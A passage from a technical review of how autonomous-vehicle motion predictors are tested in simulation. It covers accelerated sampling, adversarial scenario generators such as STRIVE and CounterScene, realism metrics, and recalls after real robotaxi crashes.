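The formula is right on average, but the estimate from a single test can be far off. In 1,000 runs, this search would test about 200 ordinary encounters. There is an 82% chance that none of them fails, which would give an estimate of about 0.2%. A single failure among them would add 4.95/1,000 and raise the estimate to 0.7%. The typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for 1,000 runs drawn at road frequencies. The search has the larger error because about a third of this predictor's failures happen in ordinary encounters, which make up only about 200 of its runs. The typical error would be smallest, at 0.11 points, if about one run in eight drew a tight gap.

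If the predictor never failed in ordinary encounters, a sample with 80% tight-gap scenarios would reach the same precision as road-frequency sampling with about a hundredth of the runs. The method saves many runs when failures are concentrated in a few situations and the tester knows which ones.

The formula also needs both probabilities. A range in a Scenic program sets the possible values and how the program draws them, not how often they occur on the road, so converting LaneGCN's 0.51 into a failure probability requires traffic data. The search must also have some chance of drawing every scenario in which the system could fail. At each step, the bandit sampler draws only from the bucket with the highest Q, so all other buckets have zero probability unless they tie. A tester who wants a failure probability should therefore use a different sampler, or use the search to find dangerous regions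 and then draw a new weighted sample.

### Accelerated testing

Importance sampling gets harder as drives get longer and more crowded. For each choice the tester has altered, the choice's probability in real traffic is divided by its probability in the test, and the drive's weight is the product of these ratios. If ten choices are each twice as likely in the test as in real traffic, the weight is 1/1,024. A few drives with unusually large weights can dominate the estimate.

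*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by altering very few choices. Most simulated drivers follow patterns from recordings of motorway driving in Michigan. Every second, each driver picks one of 33 actions (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations) with the frequency observed in similar situations. At selected moments, the program makes a dangerous action by one nearby driver more likely. Unaltered choices have a ratio of 1, so they do not affect the weight.

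A learned model estimates how much danger each manoeuvre would pose to the vehicle under test, and this estimate determines when to intervene. Testers usually don't know how that vehicle's software works, so the estimate relies on a stand-in model of it. The approach also assumes that a few choices by a few vehicles cause most crashes. Feng and colleagues support this with American records for 2018, in which about 91.5% of traffic deaths occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles. In simulated motorway driving, their method estimated accident rates as accurately as testing in unaltered traffic did, with several orders of magnitude less testing.

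Shuo Feng and others extended the work in a study published in Nature in 2023. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the researchers removed the uneventful stretches from the driving data and trained the simulated drivers only on the dangerous moments. They tested real cars in virtual traffic on two Michigan test tracks and reduced the test miles needed by 99.99%, so one mile would replace 10,000.

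The reduction is still needed in simulation. Chang and colleagues report that each simulated run on their benchmark takes about 20 seconds, so a million runs on one computer would take about 231 days.

These experiments count crashes of a whole vehicle, not prediction errors. The same weighting would work for a predictor if the tester can decide whether the predictor failed in each run. But the accuracy of the result depends on the traffic model behind p. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* calls a realistic simulation a prerequisite for accelerated testing and notes that people may drive differently near an automated vehicle. If tight gaps made up 2% of encounters around such vehicles instead of 1%, the failure probability in the example would be 0.5%, and a larger sample would not reveal the mistake.

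### Bayesian search over drivers' goals

A Scenic script requires someone to describe how the other driver behaves. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ProSim, a learned traffic model that accepts a goal position for each simulated driver. ProSim drives the car towards its goal while reacting to the ego vehicle, so the search only has to choose the goal position.

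It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a smooth surface to the results so far and estimates how uncertain that surface is at each point. The next goal is the point where the estimated danger plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. This resembles the bandit's formula, but a result at one point also changes the estimates for nearby points, whereas the bandit estimates each bucket separately. The danger score is the negative of the smallest distance between the two cars during the run.

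Mondelli and colleagues tested a planner on a change to the right-hand lane of a motorway. They ran 75 simulations from each of three starting positions and compared the search against goals spread evenly over the road.

| Other car's starting position | Collisions, evenly spread goals | Collisions, Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% |
| In front and to the right | 12% | 35% |
| Behind | 3% | 21% |

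The planner predicted that every other car would follow its lane at constant speed. In the two cases where the other car was ahead, the search found that this car could cause a rear-end collision by braking. When the other car was behind, the search found collisions in which it overtook the ego vehicle and moved into the right-hand lane ahead of it. The collisions showed that bad forecasts led to bad driving, but the forecasts came from a simple rule, so the experiment is not evidence about learned predictors.

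The other car's paths varied about as much in the search as with evenly spread goals. But that comparison covers all the runs, so the collisions could still be nearly identical. Mondelli and colleagues also note that goal positions cannot represent drivers who are drunk, distracted or panicking.

### Duplicates, severity and coverage

Two runs in which the oncoming car's speed differs by 0.1 m/s may fail for the same reason, and a search that returns to dangerous regions will produce many such pairs. The roughly 61 counterexamples in LaneGCN's hardest scenario could all come from one weakness, such as recognising turns too late.

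Chang and colleagues reduce this problem by counting distinct combinations of broken rules. Their benchmark tests driving agents, not predictors, against 19 rules, including ones on collisions, safe distances, lane keeping and comfort. It contains 200 everyday scenarios and 27 based on collision reports from California, each run 30 times. In the 100 everyday scenarios without pedestrians, a rule-based agent broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs. These roughly 2,300 counterexamples contained only 168 distinct combinations of broken rules, an average of about 14 counterexamples per combination.

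The number of combinations of broken rules is a rough guide to the number of faults, since different faults can lead to the same broken rules and one fault can lead to different ones. In one program, the ego vehicle drives straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left. The ego vehicle hit the car in one run and avoided it in another by swerving out of its lane and off the road. Both failures could have started with the same late reaction, but they count as two combinations.

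Across the benchmark, between 76.6% and 99.3% of runs were counterexamples. Rates this high are hard to interpret when a counterexample can be anything from an uncomfortable ride to a crash. Chang and colleagues therefore also calculate an error value by adding up the weights of the broken rules. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In a rulebook with weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, breaking the top rule and one of the bottom two gives 9. They then rescale the total so that breaking every rule gives 1.

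In the everyday scenarios without pedestrians, an agent trained by reinforcement learning broke a rule in 96.9% of runs, 20 percentage points more than the rule-based agent. Their average error values over all runs were almost equal, at 0.134 for the learned agent and 0.127 for the rule-based one. Dividing each average by the agent's share of failed runs gives an error per failed run of 0.14 and 0.17, respectively. The rule-based agent therefore failed less often, but its failures were somewhat worse on average.

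The error value depends on which rules an agent broke, not how badly, so a light touch and a high-speed crash count the same. Chang and colleagues measure the extent of a violation separately, using kinetic energy for collisions. Their priority order matched people's choices between pairs of recorded paths in 80.9% of cases. Individual people agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. A similar ranking for predictors could treat failing to predict the oncoming car's turn as far worse than an average error of 11 cm. The test of LaneGCN counted these two failures equally.

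Coverage concerns the scenarios that a search tried, whether they failed or not. Chang and colleagues described each everyday scenario by the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and the position and manoeuvre of every other road user. For two other cars and a pedestrian, this gave seven entries with 3,232 possible combinations. They selected 100 so that every other combination differed from at least one of them in at most two entries. But changing two entries can change both a car's position and its manoeuvre, so even the nearest selected scenario may lack the interaction that causes a failure. Thirty runs also leave much of each program's ranges unexplored, since four variables with five buckets each have 625 combinations.

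### When a search finds nothing

If a tester draws n scenarios at random and none fails, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 120 runs, the limit is 2.5%. Showing that a predictor fails in less than 0.3% of cases would take about 1,000 runs without a failure. These limits apply to real roads only if the tester samples scenarios as often as they occur there.

A guided search gives no such limit because its runs are neither random nor independent. Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals only for their evenly spread sampler, which they treated as an approximation to random sampling. Running five simulations in parallel produced 2.7 to 5 times as many samples, which narrowed the intervals to 44% to 61% of their former width.

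Their test with five vehicles shows how a search can miss failures that exist. The bandit sampler, working with five separate distance requirements in order of priority, found runs that broke all five. When they merged the requirements into one, which a run broke only by coming too close to all five vehicles, the cross-entropy sampler found no counterexample. The merged requirement treated a run that broke four requirements the same as one that broke none, so the sampler could not use partial failures to guide its search.

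A search that finds no failures is better evidence when the same method, with the same number of runs, has found known faults in similar systems. A tester can check this by planting a fault, such as making the predictor ignore oncoming cars above a certain speed, and seeing whether the search finds it. Even then, the result applies only to the ranges in the program. If the shortest gap in those ranges is 2 seconds, the search provides no evidence about how the predictor handles a driver who turns into a gap of 1.5 seconds.

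## When a simulated failure is a genuine one

A search can also return failures that are not the predictor's fault. If a simulator bug makes the oncoming car jump 5 m sideways between two time steps, every forecast of that car will be wrong, and the search will store the run as a counterexample. A wrong forecast counts against the predictor only if the movement was physically possible, a person could plausibly drive that way, and the predictor had enough information to foresee it. If the tester counts collisions instead of wrong forecasts, the ego vehicle must also have been able to avoid the collision.

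| Condition | Hard case | How a tester can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A waiting car covers 12 m in one second | Limits on acceleration, turning and grip |
| Plausible | A driver runs a red light | Recordings, crash reports or people's judgement |
| Foreseeable | A car swerves without warning | How often the same history leads to that movement |
| Avoidable | A car hits the ego vehicle from behind at a red light | A search for an escape path |

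### Possible and plausible movements

Physical limits are the easiest to check. A car that covers 12 m from a standstill in 2.5 seconds has to accelerate at 3.8 m/s², which is brisk but possible. Covering the same distance in one second would take 24 m/s², far more than any ordinary car can manage. Some simulators leave this check to the tester. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public contest for simulated road users that enforces no model of vehicle motion. Entrants submit positions and headings directly, so a simulated car could slide sideways.

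Plausibility is harder to judge because dangerous driving is unusual. Drivers do run red lights, so a tester can't reject a scenario just because it is improbable. A probability threshold strict enough to remove absurd driving may also remove the careless driving that the test is meant to cover.

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, ran into this problem with their generator, STRIVE. It takes an eight-second recording from nuScenes, keeps the first two seconds, and searches for a different six-second continuation in which another car hits the ego vehicle. The search works inside a learned traffic model that represents each car's future as a short list of numbers, z. The model can turn z into a path, and it also estimates how probable z is, given the map and the traffic so far. Each round of the search has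 four steps:

1. The model turns the current numbers into paths for all the other cars.
2. The planner under test drives through this traffic.
3. The model adjusts its own imitation of the ego vehicle to match the planner's path. The search cannot see inside the planner, so it uses this imitation to work out which changes would bring another car closer.
4. The search changes the other cars' numbers to bring one of them closer to the ego vehicle. It penalises improbable behaviour, large departures from the recording, and collisions that don't involve the ego vehicle.

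The penalty for improbable behaviour is

−(1/N) · Σᵢ γᵢ · ln p(zᵢ)

where N is the number of cars and γᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 0 for the car most likely to hit the ego vehicle and close to 1 for cars that are never near it. Rempe and colleagues added the weights because the recordings contained no collisions, so with a large penalty on every car they found it hard to produce one. As a result, the plausibility requirement is weakest for the attacker, the car whose movement the predictor most needs to forecast.

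STRIVE's attackers still drove more naturally than those of a simpler method that directly set one car's acceleration and steering. In scenes where both methods caused a collision, STRIVE's attackers had an average acceleration of 0.98 m/s², compared with 2.00 m/s² for the simpler method's. They also stayed closer to paths that occur in the recordings and left the drivable area in 10.8% of cases, compared with 16.5%, though a tester would still have to discard that 10.8%.

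Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, try to create danger by changing as little as possible. They look for the one road user whose behaviour keeps a recorded scene safe, such as a driver who yields at a merge. Where two paths cross, they score each candidate by

danger = relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5)

A car with a relative speed of 12 m/s that would reach the conflict point 1 second before or after the ego vehicle scores 8, and one that would reach it 3.5 seconds before or after scores 3. A diffusion model then generates new movements for all road users, while a guidance formula steers the selected car towards the conflict point and brings its arrival time closer to the ego vehicle's. The formula acts only on that car, and the others respond as the model has learned.

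Jing and colleagues compared CounterScene with five other generators on 100 nuScenes scenes. For each scene, they ran every generator 16 times and kept the most dangerous run. The table shows averages for runs of 8 to 10 seconds. Displacement is the average distance from the recorded paths.

| Generator | Collision rate | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 m |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 m |
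| VAE | 13.3% | 3.09 m |
| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 m |
| CTG++ | 3.7% | 2.96 m |
| CTG | 2.0% | 2.48 m |

The CounterScene paper calls CCDiff the strongest earlier method, presumably because it combines a moderate collision rate with a small displacement, but STRIVE caused more collisions. On 100 nuPlan scenes, CounterScene's lead in collisions disappeared. Both it and CCDiff reached a collision rate of 40.2% at 7 seconds, although CounterScene's displacement was smaller, at 2.02 m against 2.53 m.

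Displacement is a poor measure of plausibility. CTG caused almost no collisions, yet its paths were further from the recordings than CounterScene's. Much of the displacement must therefore depend on how well each model reproduces ordinary traffic. A small displacement also doesn't show that a person would drive that way. If a driver who yielded in the recording pulls out in front of the ego vehicle instead, the path changes by only a few metres, whether one driver in twenty would do this or one in a million.

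The choice of car affected displacement much more than the collision rate. With the same diffusion model and guidance, choosing the car at random gave a collision rate of 10.0% and a displacement of 1.02 m, compared with 11.0% and 0.72 m for CounterScene's choice. Forcing a car into a conflict seems to require more unnatural driving if it was not already close to one.

### What the predictor could have known

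Suppose a car in the next lane drives steadily for several seconds and then swerves in front of the ego vehicle. If one car in 10,000 with that history swerves, the correct probability of a swerve is 0.0001, so a predictor limited to six paths is right to leave it out, and the omission should not count as a failure.

The same swerve can still reveal a genuine failure a moment later. If the car accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², after half a second it has moved 25 cm and is moving sideways at 1 m/s. A predictor that then forecasts that the car will still be in its lane a second later fails to use evidence in its input. Testers should therefore judge each forecast by what had happened before it was made.

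Foreseeability also depends on what the input contains. A human passenger might notice that the other driver is signalling or looking at a phone, but these cues are missing when a predictor's input consists only of bounding boxes with positions and speeds. Developers may need to add that information, but a failure caused by its absence does not show that the model processes its existing input poorly.

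This condition can be hard to meet when a generator starts from a recording. STRIVE keeps the first two seconds of the recording, so the predictor receives the history of a driver who went on to do something else. If the driver was slowing down to yield, a good predictor will forecast yielding, and the generated attack will make that forecast look wrong. Later forecasts are fairer, because after two more seconds a predictor with a two-second history receives only generated movement. Tests that alter a car's past path have the reverse problem, because a different future may be reasonable after the new past.

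A tester can estimate how foreseeable a movement was by collecting recordings with similar histories and counting how often that movement followed. For rare movements, there may be too few similar recordings to do this. The tester can then show people the scene up to the start of the movement and ask what might happen next, though people will be better at identifying possible movements than at estimating their probabilities.

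### Whether the collision could have been avoided

After STRIVE causes a collision, it runs a second search for a path that would let the ego vehicle avoid it. This search keeps the other cars on their new paths and adjusts the ego vehicle's path, still preferring paths that are probable under the traffic model. If the search finds no path that avoids the collision, Rempe and colleagues discard the scenario.

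They tested two planners. One replayed the recorded path of the ego vehicle, and the other followed rules and replanned five times a second.

| Planner | Collision rate, original scenes | Collision rate, generated scenes | Collisions with an escape path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0% | 43.7% | 82.4% |
| Rule-based | 1.2% | 27.4% | 86.8% |

The rule-based planner therefore had avoidable collisions in about 24% of the generated scenes. The ego vehicle was least likely to have an escape path when it was hit from behind. Rempe and colleagues explain that the following driver's negligence, not the ego vehicle's planner, often causes these collisions.

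The search for an escape path can use the attacker's future movements, which are not available to the ego vehicle. Suppose the oncoming car in the left-turn example starts its turn when the ego vehicle is only 9.6 m, or 0.8 seconds, away. The ego vehicle needs 12 m to stop, so braking at that moment is too late. If the search can start braking two seconds earlier, it will easily find an escape, but there was no reason to brake then. To judge the predictor, a tester should start the search at the first moment when a good predictor would have forecast the turn.

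The search can also miss an escape that exists, because it is weighted toward probable paths and few drivers in ordinary recordings swerve or brake as hard as they can. Discarding a scenario because the search finds no escape may therefore remove some genuine failures.

Even if a collision was avoidable, a better forecast might not have prevented it. The rule-based planner could not change lanes, and most of the head-on collisions happened with every setting that Rempe and colleagues tried. Retuning the planner reduced collisions on generated scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised them on ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adding a second group of settings, which the planner used only when it recognised danger, kept the ordinary rate at 4.6% and reduced the rate on generated scenes to 54.3%. Neither change altered the forecasts. A tester can separate forecast errors from planner limitations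 by rerunning the scenario with perfect forecasts, as Bouzidi and colleagues did.

The main CounterScene experiments include no search for an escape path, but they report how often the ego vehicle braked hard, which Jing and colleagues treat as a sign that it had recognised a threat. In the nuScenes runs of 8 to 10 seconds, the hard-braking rate was 1.8% and the collision rate was 22.7%. If both are percentages of runs, the ego vehicle did not brake hard in most of the collisions. It may have had no warning, or it may have failed to respond to one, and only the failure to respond would be a fault in its software.

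### The Sim Agents realism score

A tester can check whether simulated road users generally behave like real ones, instead of checking scenarios one by one. In the Sim Agents Challenge, Montali and colleagues call simulated road users realistic if their behaviour matches the distribution found in real driving. They score this by measuring how probable the recorded behaviour is under the simulation.

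Each entrant simulates a recorded scene 32 times for eight seconds. For each road user being scored, the organisers build a histogram of every feature, such as speed, from all 32 runs, then look up the recorded values. Fauth (2025), in *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics*, sets out the calculation, which for features measured at every time step is

m = exp( (1/T) · Σₜ ln p(fₜ) )

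where fₜ is the recorded value at time step t, p(fₜ) is the share of simulated values in the same histogram bin, and T is the number of time steps. The realism score is a weighted average of m over ten features:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.25 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest object | 0.10 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 |
| Speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration | 0.05 each |
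| Running red lights | 0.05 |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |

Colliding, leaving the road and running a red light each count once per run, not once per time step. If a simulated car collides in 8 of the 32 runs and the recorded car did not collide, m for collisions is 24/32 = 0.75, which lowers that car's total score by 0.06.

The histograms pool all the time steps, so they lose the order of events. A car that brakes and then speeds up can have the same histogram of speeds as one that speeds up and then brakes, although at a junction one might be yielding and the other forcing its way in.

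The realism score also hardly depends on rare behaviour. Suppose one recorded scene in 1,000 contains a driver who turns across a dangerously small gap. Each scene's score lies between 0 and 1, so a simulator whose drivers never do this loses at most 0.001 from its average. Differences between simulators are much larger. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 0.755 for SMART, a model trained on 52 days of human driving, and 0.725 for drivers that learned mainly by practising against copies of themselves. SMART scored higher even though it collided more often.

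Simulated drivers that follow simple rules also score quite well. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, the rule-based simulator that also supplied traffic for SIREN-Bench. In Fauth's test on 200 scenes, a version of the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.669 and SMART scored 0.706. Scores from different tests are not strictly comparable, because Waymo has revised the metric and the scenes differ.

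Sensor noise and labelling mistakes in the recordings make some road users appear to overlap, especially in scenes with many pedestrians, and a simulator that reproduces these false collisions gets a higher score. Fauth's team exploited this in Waymo's 2025 contest for generating whole scenes, which used a slightly modified version of the score. When a scene had more than four pedestrians, their program forced every second pedestrian into a collision. In trials, this raised the score from 0.616 to 0.624, and their entry came third.

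Fauth also objects that the score, like displacement error, relies on a single recorded future per scene. A high score is therefore evidence that a simulator's ordinary traffic resembles the recordings, but it gives almost no information about whether a particular dangerous manoeuvre is plausible.

### Shared blind spots

Making simulated drivers more like the recorded ones can also hide failures. If no driver in the recordings turns across a small gap, a predictor trained on them may fail to predict such a turn, and simulated drivers trained on the same recordings may never make one. The test would then show no failure, even though the predictor would fail when a real driver made that turn.

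The simulator and the predictor being tested are often closely related. Montali and colleagues report that most entrants in the first Sim Agents Challenge built their simulated road users on existing motion predictors. If a tester uses such a simulator, the predictor being tested may be forecasting the behaviour of another motion predictor.

STRIVE provides some evidence that learned traffic models tend not to produce behaviour missing from their training data. Its model was trained on recordings without collisions and did not readily generate them until Rempe and colleagues relaxed the penalty that kept the attacking vehicle's behaviour close to the recordings. A search could then produce collisions, so the model is capable of generating them. But relaxing the penalty also weakens the reason to believe that a person would drive that way. A stricter penalty keeps the behaviour plausible but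 may exclude collisions because the recordings contain none.

More evidence comes from moving models between cities. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it in simulated Singapore traffic, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in 42% of cases. After practising against copies of itself on Singapore's map, without recordings of Singapore drivers, it did so in over 90%. Its realism score also rose, from 0.679 to about 0.765. The tests at German roundabouts showed that predictors have trouble with unfamiliar places too.

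These results show that models do badly in situations missing from their training recordings, but they don't test whether training a predictor and a simulated driver on the same recordings would hide failures in both. To test that, researchers could remove every recording of a driver turning across a small gap, train both models on the rest, and compare how often the predictor fails in the simulation and on the removed recordings. A large difference would indicate that the simulation misses failures because both models lack the same training examples.

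In the meantime, testers can use simulated drivers that follow rules or learn through self-practice instead of learning from the same recordings. Neither approach fully solves the problem. Wang and colleagues rewarded their simulated drivers for reaching their goals and penalised them for collisions and leaving the road, so the drivers had no reason to learn to drive carelessly. Crash reports are a better source of careless behaviour, and some of the scripted scenarios in the previous section came from them.

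### Repeating cases on a test track

Repeating a simulated scenario with real cars can show whether the simulator got the physics right. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a way to do this. The researchers wrote a scenario in Scenic and searched it for failures with VerifAI, the same tools later used to test LaneGCN. They then repeated selected cases on a track with a real automated vehicle and compared everyone's movements with those in the simulation. They had to limit the tests to what the track equipment could reproduce.

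A comparison like this should include repeating simulated failures with a real car, to see how many were false alarms, and repeating simulated passes, to see whether the simulator missed real failures. The result would still concern the vehicle as a whole. Indaheng and colleagues describe their later work as the first to use VerifAI on motion predictors.

*Video2Track* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from videos of real traffic instead of a simulation. A vision-language model identifies the road layout, the manoeuvres and who goes first. The system then finds a matching pair of routes on the test track and generates paths for the two cars. During the test, it keeps adjusting the other car's movement in response to the vehicle under test, so that the two reach the conflict point a chosen time apart.

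In a cut-in, the smallest difference in expected arrival times was 1.90 seconds in the video and 1.83 seconds on the track. In a left turn, the corresponding values were 2.91 and 2.60 seconds. When Tian and colleagues set targets of 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds for the left turn, the averages over five runs were 2.24, 3.19, 3.54 and 5.09 seconds. The system could also create much closer encounters, with average differences of 0.48 seconds for the cut-in and 0.84 seconds for the left turn.

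A real car performed these manoeuvres, so they were physically possible. But a computer was driving it and reacting several times a second to the vehicle under test to reach a target, which a careless human driver would not do. The experiment is therefore little evidence that the closest encounters are plausible. Tian and colleagues also scored no forecasts. To test a predictor this way, they would have to record its forecasts on the track and compare them with its forecasts for the same scenario in simulation.

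## What simulated prediction failures show about vehicles on the road

In about half of the simulated runs where an oncoming car turned into the same road as the ego vehicle, none of LaneGCN's six paths ended within 1 m of the car. To conclude from such a result that automated taxis are unsafe, one has to accept four premises:

1. The model in the test resembles the one in the vehicle.
2. The scenarios resemble what the vehicle meets on the road.
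3. The failures would make the vehicle drive worse.
4. The rest of the vehicle does not compensate for them.

The same simulated failure rate can correspond to very different crash rates on the road. Suppose a predictor fails in half of a generated set of scenarios, 1 in 100 real encounters resembles that set, and 1 in 10 failures would lead to a crash if nothing else intervened. If the rest of the vehicle fails to intervene 1 time in 1,000, the predictor causes a crash in 1 in 2 million encounters. If it fails to intervene 1 time in 10, the predictor causes a crash in 1 in 20,000 encounters.

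Earlier sections covered simulator realism and the consequences of prediction errors. The other two premises depend on how companies build their vehicles, and official crash and recall files provide some evidence on both.

### The tested model and the deployed one

LaneGCN learned from public recordings and received clean positions from the simulator. A company's predictor can learn from the company's own fleet and must rely on what the sensors detect, so the two may fail in different situations. Even testing a copy of the company's design would not establish how the company's predictor fails, because in the *STEP* experiments, retraining one design on different parts of a dataset could change its ranking.

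Recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, suggest that at least some deployed vehicles recently had a separate predictor, without which the comparison would be harder still. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a wrong prediction of another car's movement, after which the vehicle may plan a path "based on the inaccurate prediction". The *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, describes a forecast of an oncoming car's movement and a separate safety feature, the "reflexive planner", that braked in response to the danger.

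This wording does not prove that prediction and planning were separate networks, because a single network can output both forecasts and the ego vehicle's own path, and engineers might describe its errors in the same way. Waymo's 2026 filings mostly describe what its vehicles did, so it remains unclear how its newest software is built. Hu and colleagues describe a shift in research towards single networks, but that is only indirect evidence of what companies deploy.

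The driving system's architecture determines which tests are possible. If the predictor is a separate module, a tester can score its forecasts and then replace them with perfect ones to see whether the driving improves. If one network outputs both forecasts and a driving path, the tester can still score the forecasts, but the path may not depend on them. If the network outputs only a driving path, the tester can judge the network only by how the vehicle drives.

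A test result also applies to only one version of the software. Cruise introduced the fault behind its 2023 recall in a release on 12 January and removed it on 25 March. A test in December would not have found the fault, and a result from February would have been out of date by April.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The system classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

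According to *Blind Spot*, the system reset its tracking each time the label changed, so it did not detect that she was moving into the vehicle's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still. Smart Cities Dive also attributes the failure to predict her path to the changing labels.

The vehicle had enough time to stop. If it slowed steadily from 45 mph to its impact speed of 39 mph, it was about 105 m away when it first detected her. Braking at 2 m/s² from then on would have stopped it just before it reached her.

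Ordinary distance scores can detect this kind of failure. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 4.2 m in three seconds, so a forecast that she stays still is a miss under both Argoverse's and Waymo's limits. A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk is easy to script. But a typical test would not have reproduced the failure, because it gives the predictor one fixed label and an unbroken history for each road user. To reproduce it, the tester would have to change the label during the run and delete the history whenever the label changed, or test the predictor together with the perception software.

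A stability test could also have exposed the problem. The tester would keep the pedestrian's movement the same, change only her label, and compare the forecasts. Some difference is reasonable, since cyclists and pedestrians move differently, but a new label should not lead the model to predict that someone crossing the road will stay still.

### Two Cruise crashes

A crash on 3 June 2022 resembles the left-turn example, except that the automated vehicle was turning. A Cruise vehicle was turning left across a junction while an oncoming car approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The software predicted that the car would turn right, into the Cruise vehicle's path, so the Cruise vehicle braked hard. The car went straight on and hit the Cruise vehicle's right rear side. Cruise recalled the software on 80 vehicles.

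Cruise considers the forecast reasonable because of the lane the car was in, and the police put most of the blame on the other driver. But the car's speed was evidence against a right turn. A car turning with a radius of 10 m skids above about 19 mph, according to the formula Bahari and colleagues used for bends. Slowing from 40 mph to 19 mph at 6 m/s² takes about 21 m, so a car that was closer to the turn than that and had not braked could hardly have made it. Cruise gives no distances, so this evidence may have come too late to help.

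An outcome score would have counted this as an error, because going straight and turning right are different outcomes. Simulated traffic that always obeys lane markings could not have produced this crash, but a scripted scenario could have if someone had thought to include a speeding driver who ignores a turn-only lane.

Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. Unlike LaneGCN's miss rate, this figure comes from real roads, so it can be used to estimate a failure probability. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on a single incident. If the turns were comparable and independent, the true rate could be as high as one in 26,000, at 95% confidence.

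Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 300 vehicles, describes the later crash. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus in San Francisco pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise vehicle. The software detected both sections of the bus, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front. When the bus slowed, the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The Cruise vehicle braked too late and ran into the back of the bus.

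If the bus slowed at 1 m/s² while the forecast kept it at constant speed, the forecast would be 4.5 m too far forward after three seconds, a miss under either benchmark's limits. This scenario is difficult to generate because a simulator that represents each road user as one box cannot reproduce the failure. The simulator needs a bus with two linked sections and sensors that can lose sight of one of them.

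### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the next lane, where the Waymo vehicle was approaching from behind. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, Waymo attributes both collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's movement.

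Waymo does not describe the path its software predicted. The software may have relied too much on the direction the pickup was facing, which differed from its direction of travel. If the two differed by 10 degrees at 10 m/s, a forecast that followed the facing direction would be about 5 m off to the side after three seconds, more than the width of a lane. The constant-velocity rule uses only the direction of travel and would have predicted the path well, so a large disagreement between it and a learned predictor would have been a useful warning.

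A learned traffic model would be unlikely to generate a case this rare. A script that varied the angle between the direction a vehicle faces and the direction it moves could have produced it, even if nobody had thought of tow trucks. But a plausibility check might have discarded the run, because a vehicle moving at an angle to its heading looks like a simulator error.

The two collisions illustrate the difference between a counterexample rate and a failure probability. Waymo calls the chance of meeting such a combination of vehicles exceptionally low, so the failure probability over all driving was tiny. But once the pickup was on the road, at least two Waymo vehicles failed in the same way within minutes. Their failures were not independent because they ran similar software, whereas the failures of two human drivers might have been independent.

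### Zoox in Las Vegas

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. In its recall of 270 vehicles, Zoox describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the robotaxi might plan its path based on an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going. In Las Vegas, the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid the car, Carrier Management (2025) reports.

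This is the reverse of the left-turn example, where the model predicted that a car would wait and the car moved. Wrongly predicting that a car will move can also cause a crash, though it may seem the safer mistake. For example, the ego vehicle might steer towards the space the car was predicted to vacate.

The smallest final error among the six predicted paths (minFDE) could miss this failure because it ignores the probability assigned to each path. If a path with little probability had the car stopping in the right place, minFDE would be close to zero, but the negative log-likelihood would be high. Checking whether the predictor was generally overconfident would require many similar driveway cases, because a single stopped car is consistent with a correct forecast that 95% of such cars keep going.

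A Scenic program could easily include this scenario by varying how far the car creeps and whether it stops, but it would also have to vary the robotaxi's speed. Braking at 6 m/s² takes about 15 m from 30 mph and 27 m from 40 mph, so at lower speeds the robotaxi can correct its plan later and still stop in time. A closed-loop search limited to 30 mph might therefore have found no collision even if the forecasts were equally overconfident.

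### Whether the rest of the vehicle compensates

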